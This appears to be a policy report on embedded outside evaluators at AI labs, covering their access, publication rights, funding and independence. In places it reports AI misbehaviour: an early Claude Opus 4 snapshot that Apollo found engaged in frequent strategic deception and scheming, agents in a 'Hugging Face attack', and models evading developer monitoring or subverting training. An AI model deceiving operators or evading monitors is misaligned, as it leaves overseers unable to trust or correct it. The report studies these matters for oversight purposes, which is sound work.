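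Studying one large training run is a sensible choice, because the Hugging Face inquiry barely covered how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training, and such a study could begin to explain this. But it would not show how OpenAI's other models behave, or how the company uses them. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is narrower than that of METR's proposed alignment assessments, which would survey misalignment broadly.

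The other planned assessment is of OpenAI's monitoring. METR has already taken part in one exercise to attack the company's internal monitors. OpenAI intends the next one to be broader, but it and METR had only a preliminary agreement and had not settled the scope.

#### Transluce and Goodfire

Transluce will spend six weeks examining the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on models after their main training, to judge how good the tests are and what they leave out. OpenAI will provide selected public and unreleased models, the tests and their results, data on model behaviour, and documents from its safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use). A good result means little if the test omits the most dangerous behaviour, so the review could affect how much weight people give to OpenAI's other evidence.

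thezvi notes that Transluce will not be able to share results about internal-only models with the public. This is a serious limitation, since most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models and deeper access to the tests. It would also cover how test results influence decisions to release a model.

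Goodfire's researchers will analyse models' internals during training, so that OpenAI can find and correct unwanted behaviour. Their main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a team that helps fix a model is poorly placed to give the public an independent assessment of it.

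### The arrangements compared

The table sets METR's placement at Anthropic beside the four OpenAI agreements.

| Arrangement | Task and scale | Access to systems and staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices; six people | Similar to internal risk teams, with a few excluded categories; Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories |
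| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion; six people for four months | Selected models, data, records and monitoring systems; staff approved by OpenAI | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions; restrictions on information from staff |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run; broader test of monitoring not yet settled | Samples of saved models, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Report to come |
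| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests; six weeks | Selected models, tests and safety documents; staff approved by OpenAI | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internals during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some public findings |

METR's task at Anthropic is by far the broadest. Most of OpenAI's assessors have a defined technical question, which may help them reach a clear answer within a few weeks or months. A team with wide access and a general task could spend a long time deciding what to examine. But an assessor with a narrow question may see signs of a different problem and have no right to investigate it.

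### Do OpenAI's pilots meet Altman's pledge?

Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but none of the November agreements gives an assessor access that broad. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessor's team and choose which employees they may interview. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. These are all legitimate concerns, but together they could let OpenAI withhold much of what an assessor might ask for.

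Mother Jones compares these terms with a standard METR described in October. METR said that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She thought interviews were important because employees can point out what an assessor has overlooked. She also said that none of the assessors had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. These could show an assessor what researchers were worried about before anyone prepared an official answer. They would also include a lot of irrelevant and personal information, so OpenAI might reasonably want to restrict access,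 but it could offer supervised searches of relevant channels.

Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, said that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. The three argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. They are in a dispute with the company, but the published restrictions support their main point.

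thezvi identifies another gap, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR can publish on Anthropic's practices. At OpenAI, Apollo might find good evidence that a model did not try to subvert its training, while nobody outside learned whether the company had skipped a safety review that its own policy required.

OpenAI disputes that the access is shallow. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurance, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, and had chosen the ones most important for assessing its safety claims. OpenAI also told Boise State Public Radio that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved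 list.

The lack of a standard helps to explain why the four sets of terms differ. It is a weaker excuse for falling short of the pledge, because Altman himself had named a fairly clear standard and Anthropic had begun to apply a similar one a month earlier. Security is a better reason to start cautiously, particularly with four organisations arriving at about the same time. Anthropic, too, gives its other evaluators much less access than it gives METR, and Apollo's right to report unfavourable findings is stronger than anything SecureBio had in its pilot.

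Even some critics see the agreements as worthwhile. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, called the scope of METR's work extremely narrow but considered the collaborations a reasonable first step. thezvi was glad that OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to, and saw an excellent sign in the company's later release of data on its models' perplexity (a measure of how well they predict text). Whether OpenAI intends to go further should become clearer in early 2027. Transluce hopes to examine release decisions then, and Apollo's four months are due to end around the same time if they began at the announcement.

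### Google, Meta and xAI

As of late November 2026, Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced embedded evaluators. Google and Meta have some experience of in-depth outside assessment, since both took part in the Frontier Risk Report that METR published in May, but xAI did not take part in that report.

All three have signed the White House Accord, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The signatories promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could apparently keep that promise by hiring an outside firm to check its controls, without giving anyone employee-level access.

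## Who may publish findings and who must act on them

If an outside evaluator discovers that a new model can reliably evade its developer's monitoring, the evaluator could tell the developer, a regulator or the public, or try to stop the release. These are four separate powers, and an evaluator with one may lack the others.

Almost every arrangement lets evaluators report their findings to the developer, which is usually why the developer invited them. If they used an unreleased model or confidential documents, their contract determines whether they can inform the public, and it may also prevent them from going to a regulator. None of the agreements that Anthropic or OpenAI has described publicly lets an evaluator stop a release.

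The law has so far given evaluators few powers of their own, and permission to test a model doesn't include the power to block it. CNBC (2026) reports that California passed two laws in September on independent verification organisations, which a government would license to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. A federal bill introduced in July contains a similar plan.

### What a contract can prevent

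OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes from the company's agreements with outside groups for pre-release assessments. An evaluator could publish non-commercial research only after OpenAI had reviewed it and approved it in writing. Confidential information included unreleased models, their outputs, and anything the evaluator created or discovered by using them. It also included the terms of the agreement, so an evaluator might need permission even to disclose the conditions of its work.

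Each version or snapshot of a model counted separately, so a finding about an early snapshot could remain confidential after OpenAI released a later one. Findings about models that OpenAI kept for internal use could also remain confidential. Under one excerpt, most confidentiality duties ended after two years, except those covering trade secrets. Evaluators had more freedom to publish results from public versions, but OpenAI had already decided to release those versions.

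The same excerpt allowed disclosures required by a law or court, such as a response to a subpoena, if the evaluator tried to limit them and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. Nothing in the excerpts allowed an evaluator to send a worrying finding to a regulator on its own initiative, although the full agreements may have contained other exceptions.

OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Both are good reasons for review, because an evaluator can accidentally expose a security hole or misread a log. But a general right of approval also lets a company block a report for worse reasons. Apollo's November 2026 agreement is better in this respect, since OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

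### What readers can infer from a report

If companies can veto reports, the published ones may give too favourable a picture even when each is accurate. Suppose evaluators carry out 100 assessments and find a serious problem in 20. If companies block half of those 20 reports, readers see 90 reports, of which 10 (about 11%) describe a serious problem, compared with 20% of all assessments.

A company that can redact a report but not block its publication may still be able to remove the evidence that would persuade people. Narrow redaction categories help readers guess what is missing. If a contract lets the company remove only customer data and details of its chips, readers can expect a finding about careless monitoring to stay in the report. The company could remove that finding if the contract lets it redact "confidential information" and the term covers everything the evaluator learned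 from an unreleased model.

Readers learn more from a redacted report if the evaluator can say what kind of material the company removed and whether it mattered. They can then also learn something when the evaluator does not comment on a redaction, as with those METR did not flag in its Frontier Risk Report. An evaluator without the right to comment on redactions would have to stay silent whether the company had removed a trivial detail or the main finding.

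A fixed notice period, such as the week METR gave companies before publishing one report, lets a company correct errors and prepare a response. An approval process with no deadline can delay a report until after the decision it concerns, which may be nearly as effective as a veto.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found that it engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo explicitly advised against deploying that version. The advice covered use inside Anthropic as well as public release. Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming, but it objected to how often the model schemed when deception would help it.

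Anthropic released a later version of Opus 4 in May and included Apollo's advice in the system card. It deserves credit for disclosing the advice, because few readers would otherwise have known that an evaluator had opposed deploying any version of the model.

The evidence that Apollo stopped a dangerous release is weak. Anthropic wrote that Apollo's findings largely matched what its own staff had already seen. It thought the behaviour arose mainly because the snapshot followed harmful instructions in its system prompt too readily, a problem Anthropic had not yet fixed when Apollo ran its tests. Anthropic would probably have worked on this without Apollo's advice, though the advice may have made the problem seem more urgent or made it harder to release the model without a fix.

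Apollo's results also couldn't show whether the fix worked, because they came from the snapshot, which predated it. An obvious fault can also hide subtler ones. If a model deceives people whenever its instructions encourage it to, testers may not notice that it sometimes deceives people for other reasons. So another round of outside testing on the repaired model would have been valuable even if Anthropic was right about the main cause.

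### METR's recommendations on gpt-oss

The effect of METR's advice to OpenAI later in 2025 is easier to trace. OpenAI was preparing to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b, after which anyone could retrain the model and OpenAI could not withdraw it. OpenAI estimated the worst that could happen by training versions of the model to comply with harmful requests and to perform better at dangerous biology and hacking tasks. It asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method because few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat the experiments.

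METR (2025) describes the scope as intentionally narrow. Recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk and propose either extra tests or better ways of bringing out dangerous abilities. OpenAI also had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. The reviewers received a draft paper, details of the training data and transcripts from an earlier model, and had a one-hour question session with the paper's authors.

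METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as high-urgency. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. Of four biology tests, ProtocolQA was the only one on which OpenAI's earlier o3 model had not beaten the expert baseline. The ProtocolQA score therefore seemed especially likely to determine whether OpenAI would rate a model's biological capability as "High", the level at which its Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards.

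OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, and reran all the models. It also had o3 insert errors into biology protocols to create training data that was more like the test. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI says it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all the reviewers, including nine of the 12 marked high-urgency.

OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. By METR's count, OpenAI followed five of its seven suggestions for bringing out the model's abilities but only two of its six suggestions for additional tests. This may be partly because improving an experiment is often quicker than building a new one.

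METR considered five of its six urgent requests met. In the remaining request, METR had asked for clear criteria for rating a model's capability as High. OpenAI first replied that it made a holistic judgement. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not reveal them, its reasons for them, or how it had set them.

OpenAI had to approve METR's summary before publication and required one material change. While discussing this request for clear criteria, METR had mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI considered the draft confidential and asked METR to remove the reference. METR said its conclusions had not changed and explained the edit in a footnote. Readers therefore know that the versions differed in a way METR thought relevant to the weakest part of OpenAI's response, but not what the difference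 was. METR published the summary on 23 October, more than two months after OpenAI released the model, and gave no reason for the delay.

The review clearly changed the tests, since the changes match specific recommendations and OpenAI credits the reviewers. There is no comparable evidence that it changed the decision to release. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained versions did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity, and OpenAI published the weights. A worse result might have led to a different decision, but OpenAI kept its thresholds secret, so outsiders can't tell how much worse it would have had to be.

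Still, better tests gave the decision-makers better evidence, which is valuable even if they would have released the model anyway. OpenAI also explained why it had rejected some of the advice, though neither METR nor the law could have made it do so. The explanations let outsiders see which advice it had rejected and dispute its reasons.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators often depend on employees to tell them which records to ask for and which reassuring documents to doubt. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack.

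In September OpenAI was investigating a suspected leak about the design of its models. The Wall Street Journal's account, carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reports that security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators. Greenblatt, who has since joined METR, denies leaking confidential information to the press.

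Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not tell him what he had done wrong. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible, but said he had removed company secrets from it and had permission to discuss it. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, had opened one sensitive message by mistake, and had reported it immediately. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company.

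OpenAI's statement of 9 October, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), says an investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It describes a significant breach of trust beyond what they had discussed publicly, and denies that they were fired for raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. METR declined to comment.

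The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have evidence about former employees that it can't properly publish, and someone can mishandle information while doing valuable safety work. But OpenAI's public statements are too vague to test, and Korbak and Balesni say they never learned exactly what they had done.

The dismissals could discourage employees from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI was justified. An engineer who is unsure what the rules allow will probably say less than they permit. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang's worry that employees will be too afraid to tell auditors what is really going on. Balesni said former colleagues feared that OpenAI would search their phones. These accounts come from people in a dispute with the company, so they can't show how widespread the fear is. But if the staff evaluators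 interview are afraid, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

Companies have secrets to protect, including model designs that would help competitors. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports that the three researchers asked OpenAI in their open letter to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. That seems reasonable whichever side is right, because clear rules would protect honest employees and make it easier for OpenAI to show that someone had broken them.

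On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Sam Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. They also asked him to explain by 13 November what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that their letter also cited warnings from two other OpenAI employees, who had told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Congress in August. An evaluator who could talk freely to staff might have heard about the warnings much sooner.

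Korbak and Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI did include METR in its November agreements but kept control over which employees some of the assessors may interview.

### What companies should disclose, and to whom

Evaluators would depend less on individual employees if companies routinely disclosed more. METR's *Featured Research* describes a June 2025 note that sets out areas where companies could be more open about risk, with specific technical questions for a developer to answer. Such questions are more useful than a general promise of transparency because readers can see which ones a company has avoided.

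In its gpt-oss review that October, for example, METR wanted to know what test results would lead OpenAI to rate a model's capability as High. METR wrote that a developer would ideally publish its thresholds and not change them for each new release, although this is difficult when it introduces new tests. As a compromise, the developer could regularly update the thresholds and show them to the public or outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them. This would make it harder to move a threshold after seeing an inconvenient result.

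By November 2025, METR staff had also contributed to STREAM, a standard for what developers should share to show that their evaluations are rigorous. At that time, the standard focused on chemical and biological weapons.

METR does not think companies should publish everything, because transparency can conflict with security. A report might explain how to get around a monitor that the company is still repairing, or contain details that would help someone make a biological weapon. In such cases the evaluator could send the full report confidentially to people with the authority to act on it.

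An evaluator could report its findings to the company's board. Directors can question executives and order a delay, and they can usually read trade secrets without creating a new risk of leaks. But they have a duty to the company and may be reluctant to postpone a profitable product. A regulator is more independent and could compare reports from several companies, though it would need the expertise to understand them, secure systems to store them, and legal power to act on them.

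Confidential reporting also removes the public pressure that gives evaluators much of their influence. To keep some of that pressure, an evaluator could publish its overall conclusion and say who had received the full report and when. The recipient could then have a deadline to explain what it had done in response. OpenAI voluntarily gave such an explanation for the gpt-oss recommendations. The evaluator would need the right to send the report without the developer's approval, because otherwise the developer could block a confidential report as easily as a public one.

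## Funding and independence

An evaluator that has the right to publish a damaging report may still hesitate if it could lose money or future work by doing so. Most arguments about evaluators' independence concern who pays them, but a developer can also influence an evaluator through ownership, other business, job offers to its staff, control over the evaluation's scope, and the power to deny access for future evaluations.

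### The parts of independence

The most obvious threat to an evaluator's independence is being paid by the company it evaluates. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in an interview with CNBC whether an auditor that publishes an unfavourable report will lose business. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, an evaluator that hopes for another contract has an incentive to favour the client.

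Ownership can also weaken an evaluator's independence. An evaluator that holds shares in a developer loses money if its findings lower their value, and a developer that owns part of an evaluator may influence who runs it. The link can also be indirect, for example if one investment fund owns shares in both.

An evaluator's other business with a developer can be worth far more than the evaluation. Arthur Andersen earned large consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. After Enron collapsed, the US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, but no similar rule covers AI evaluators.

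Evaluators' staff may also have future jobs at AI companies in mind. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (2026) compared the flow of outside experts into AI companies with the revolving door between regulators and industry. It put the median pay of US professors of philosophy, political science and economics at $80,000 to $124,000, depending on the field, and said an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earned nearly three times that. The comparison is with academics' pay, but evaluators' staff have skills that AI companies want at least as much.

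People also move from AI companies to evaluators, which would be hard to staff without them. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard, says that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. Having worked at an AI company doesn't necessarily make someone lenient. Daniel Kokotajlo, the mission director on Apollo's board, used to work at OpenAI and is now one of the industry's harsher critics.

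A developer that controls the scope of an evaluation can affect the result without influencing anyone's judgement. The Hugging Face investigators could be impartial and still say nothing about OpenAI's safeguards, which OpenAI had left outside their task.

Evaluators also need developers to give them access to the next model, which makes it hard to refuse poor terms. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test the model's biology capabilities. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and, according to its disclosure, got only four days. The AEF-1 standard for outside evaluations says that at least 20 are often necessary. Kokotajlo told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

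### Depending on a company without taking its money

METR takes no fees from AI companies, but it has acknowledged in a report that its work with non-public models and its free use of AI products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. The Hugging Face inquiry alone used about $400,000 in free OpenAI computing credits.

METR could probably pay for much of its own computing now that it has more money, at least for models sold to the public. But it can't buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refuses. Losing that access could also reduce METR's income, since donors presumably support it partly because it can examine evidence that others can't.

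METR also has personal ties to the companies. It disclosed that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one project had close personal relationships with company employees. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, under which it weighs possible bias against the skills a project needs. Some critics doubt that METR is independent because it has links with people who work at or have invested in Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* names David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as one of these critics.

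These ties don't show that METR has softened a particular finding. Its sharp public criticism of Anthropic's risk reports is some evidence that it can resist the pressure. But METR said that its need for good relationships affected how it handled redactions in the Frontier Risk Report, so refusing fees has not removed the pressure entirely.

### Where the money comes from

#### Philanthropy

In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because some of the committed money may arrive over several years. Even so, METR can now plan much larger projects.

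METR names many of its supporters, including several foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and The Audacious Project, which gave METR its first large institutional funding. It can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. METR doesn't mention former employees or outside investors when it states this rule, though they may also own large stakes in those companies.

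AVERI similarly refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts computing credits from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, said it took no compensation for its work on the secure-enclave test of a Google DeepMind model.

Donations let an evaluator study questions that no developer would pay it to ask, such as whether a developer's risk report is convincing. But donors can lose interest, and they have their own priorities. If most of the money comes from people worried about losing control of AI, evaluators may neglect harms that worry other people more. Donations also don't oblige developers to cooperate with the evaluator.

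#### Fees and venture capital

Apollo Research, by contrast, says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair compensation and that it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. Its funding comes from earlier philanthropic grants, payment for evaluations, venture investment, and sales of its tool for monitoring coding agents.

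Apollo won't accept work if the pay depends on the outcome. It also refuses separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it bars anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from working on that organisation's evaluation. These rules address the most direct conflicts, but Apollo still has an incentive to win repeat business and can still take money from an investor who also owns shares in a frontier developer. Apollo published the policy two months before announcing that it would become a for-profit company. The policy doesn't list Apollo's investors, so outsiders can't check for such overlaps.

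Venture capital can help an evaluator grow without relying on a few developers for fees. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how models perform on industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August and has grown from eight employees to roughly 30 this year, CNBC reports. But investors expect a return, and an evaluator may earn more by selling tools or benchmarks to AI companies than by investigating them. Apollo's public-benefit status and mission director give it some protection, but neither guarantees that it will assign staff to investigations when commercial work is more profitable.

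#### Public money

Governments already pay for a little of this work. The UK AI Security Institute helps fund METR, which also earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on how to assess loss-of-control risks. Public money frees an evaluator from having to please developers, but it can make the evaluator cautious about criticising the government. A new administration may also cut the budget. Mixing public money with donations reduces the harm if either source ends.

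### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would be its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find faults, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic has not said how much of its share will go to Accenture.

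Anthropic pays Accenture directly. It said the work was important and urgent enough to justify this, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* traces that position to a policy framework Anthropic published in June. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic was therefore using a funding model it thought should eventually be replaced.

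#### The existing business

Anthropic and Accenture had announced a commercial partnership in December 2025. They formed a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, according to TechInformed. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers were to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which made Accenture the tool's largest customer. Anthropic also said the companies would jointly invest in a centre inside Accenture to design services based on Claude.

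Accenture therefore has two reasons to avoid a damaging finding. Anthropic might not renew the evaluation contract, and clients might become less willing to buy Accenture's Claude services. The second reason would remain even if a government paid for every evaluation.

Accenture's size helps with the first problem, because it could survive losing Anthropic as a client much more easily than a small evaluator could. But the managers responsible for the Anthropic account may still strongly want to keep it. Accenture also announced a similar partnership with OpenAI days before the Anthropic one (Constellation Research, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, 2025). Working with both companies gives it less reason to favour Anthropic over OpenAI, but more reason to avoid findings that would make businesses wary of AI in general.

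#### The open letter and Anthropic's response

More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times reports that they set three minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and it should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

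Direct payment alone doesn't violate these conditions, and nobody has reported that Accenture's fee depends on its results. The existing partnership is much harder to reconcile with the second condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* also raised this conflict.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered the letter directly. It did not respond to NPR about Accenture's other business, and NPR found that neither company's press release acknowledged the possible conflict. In October Anthropic published criteria for its evaluators, which include holding no equity in the company they assess and not depending on it financially or operationally. The same announcement lists Accenture as one of Anthropic's evaluators. Given its size, Accenture may well meet the criterion of financial independence while still having a strong interest in Claude's success.

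Anthropic still has reasonable grounds for using Accenture. Accenture can supply many more people than METR, and it knows how businesses use AI, which may help it find faults that a safety nonprofit would overlook. The agreement isn't exclusive, so Anthropic can also have other organisations evaluate the same things. But a favourable report from Accenture would be closer to the work of a paid tester than to an independent assessment. An unfavourable report would be unusually credible, because publishing it would go against Accenture's commercial interest.

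Anthropic and Accenture could reduce the conflict of interest by not tying the evaluators' pay and promotion to sales of Claude services, and by disclosing how much they earn from each other. They could also agree to a fixed evaluation contract of several years, so that Anthropic couldn't end it after one unfavorable report.

### The Gujarat experiment

Some of the best evidence on whether payment by the audited company corrupts audits comes from pollution control in India. Gujarat required certain industrial plants to commission yearly environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative to this arrangement with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

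A two-year experiment randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the usual system. In the other, each plant was randomly assigned an auditor, who earned a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles. Back-checks put the true share at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which is hard to explain as honest error.

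Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest firms. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters.

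#### What carries over to AI

The experiment strongly supports the worry about fees. Auditors gave much less accurate reports when the company they assessed chose and paid them, and the same auditors gave more accurate reports when their incentives changed. Anthropic chose and pays Accenture, so their arrangement has both of the features that the experiment removed.

The effect that Duflo and colleagues found would probably not be the same size for AI evaluators. They tested several changes together, so their main comparison can't show how much random assignment would achieve without back-checks, or how much central payment would achieve alone. METR already takes no money from the companies it assesses, but it depends on them for access, and a central fund would not change that.

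Pollution is also much easier to check than an AI model's behaviour. An engineer can return to a chimney, repeat the measurement by an agreed method and compare it with a legal limit. Two competent evaluators might honestly disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its operators, and the developer might have changed the model before the second evaluator tested it.

This makes back-checks weaker. Suppose an auditor gains *G* from a false report, someone checks a fraction *q* of reports, a check exposes a false report with probability *d*, and the auditor loses *L* if exposed. On average, the auditor benefits from lying only if *G* is greater than *q* × *d* × *L*. If someone checks one report in five and checks always expose false reports, the loss has to be more than five times the gain to deter lying. If checks expose only half of the false reports they cover, the loss has to be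 more than ten times the gain.

Back-checks would still work for parts of an AI evaluation. A second team could rerun a sample of tests on a saved copy of the model, or classify the same transcripts without seeing the first team's answers. A broad judgement that risk is low would be harder to check, though the second team could at least look for evidence the first team had ignored.

A regulator could also penalise Gujarat's plants, which gave them a reason to reduce pollution once the audits became more truthful. An honest report about an AI company might have less effect if nobody can make the company respond.

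### Changing who pays and who chooses

#### A pooled levy

Developers could pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their revenue or computing power, and an independent board could pay evaluators from it. A developer would owe the same amount whether or not its last evaluation report was favourable. MINT reports that Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding, and Anthropic supports the idea in principle.

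The largest developers could probably afford to finance a shared fund for evaluators, since Anthropic alone expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Deciding who controls the fund would be harder. If the developers appoint its board, they could collectively favour undemanding evaluators without any single company having obvious influence.

Industry funding has raised similar concerns in medicines regulation. *Pathways to independence*, a letter in the medical journal BMJ, argues that the European Medicines Agency should be publicly funded instead of relying on the fees drug companies pay for its services. It also raises concerns about repeated contact between agency staff and a company long before the company submits a drug for approval. A levy on AI companies would avoid payment for individual assessments, but evaluators embedded in those companies would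 still have close contact with them every day.

#### Assignment by a neutral body

A neutral body could both choose and pay the evaluator. This would protect independence better than a levy alone, because a developer that chooses its own evaluator can reward a lenient one with work even if the money comes from elsewhere.

Pure random assignment would suit AI poorly. Andrew Freedman, who leads the policy nonprofit Fathom, estimates that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Few of them could assess both biological weapons risk and a training run. A body could instead choose at random from those with the right expertise and security, after excluding any with a serious conflict of interest. If only two or three qualified, developers could often guess which would be chosen, but they still couldn't pick the one they preferred.

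Developers could agree to have evaluators assigned to them without a law requiring it, but they could also leave the arrangement whenever they disliked an assignment. Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing evaluators would help only if the licensing authority was willing to withdraw licences. Otherwise, evaluators could still compete for clients by being easy to satisfy.

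#### Disclosure of financial ties

Evaluators could immediately disclose much more about their funding. *Funders*, by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, is a useful model. It lists the amount and date of every donation of $70,000 or more, including $22,732,096 from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) in October 2026. METR's funding page names its main donors but doesn't give amounts, so readers can't tell whether one donor provides most of the money.

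A good disclosure would also cover free computing, other contracts, investors with stakes in developers, and staff who own shares in a company they assess. AEF-1 already includes questions about conflicts of interest. Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust a report, but it doesn't remove the conflict. Accenture, for example, would still have a financial interest in Claude's sales even if it disclosed how much it earns from Claude.

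#### Cooling-off periods

An evaluator could stop new employees from assessing a former employer for a year or two, and stop staff from discussing jobs with a company while they are assessing it. A longer ban on joining any frontier developer after leaving the evaluator would offer more protection but would probably deter good candidates, who are already scarce. Under a narrower rule in Sarbanes–Oxley, an accounting firm can't audit a listed company if one of the company's top financial officers worked on its audit for the firm within the previous year.

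Cooling-off periods don't address shares that a former employee still owns. Apollo's recusal rule does, and other evaluators could adopt it without losing many staff, since a recused person can still work on other projects.

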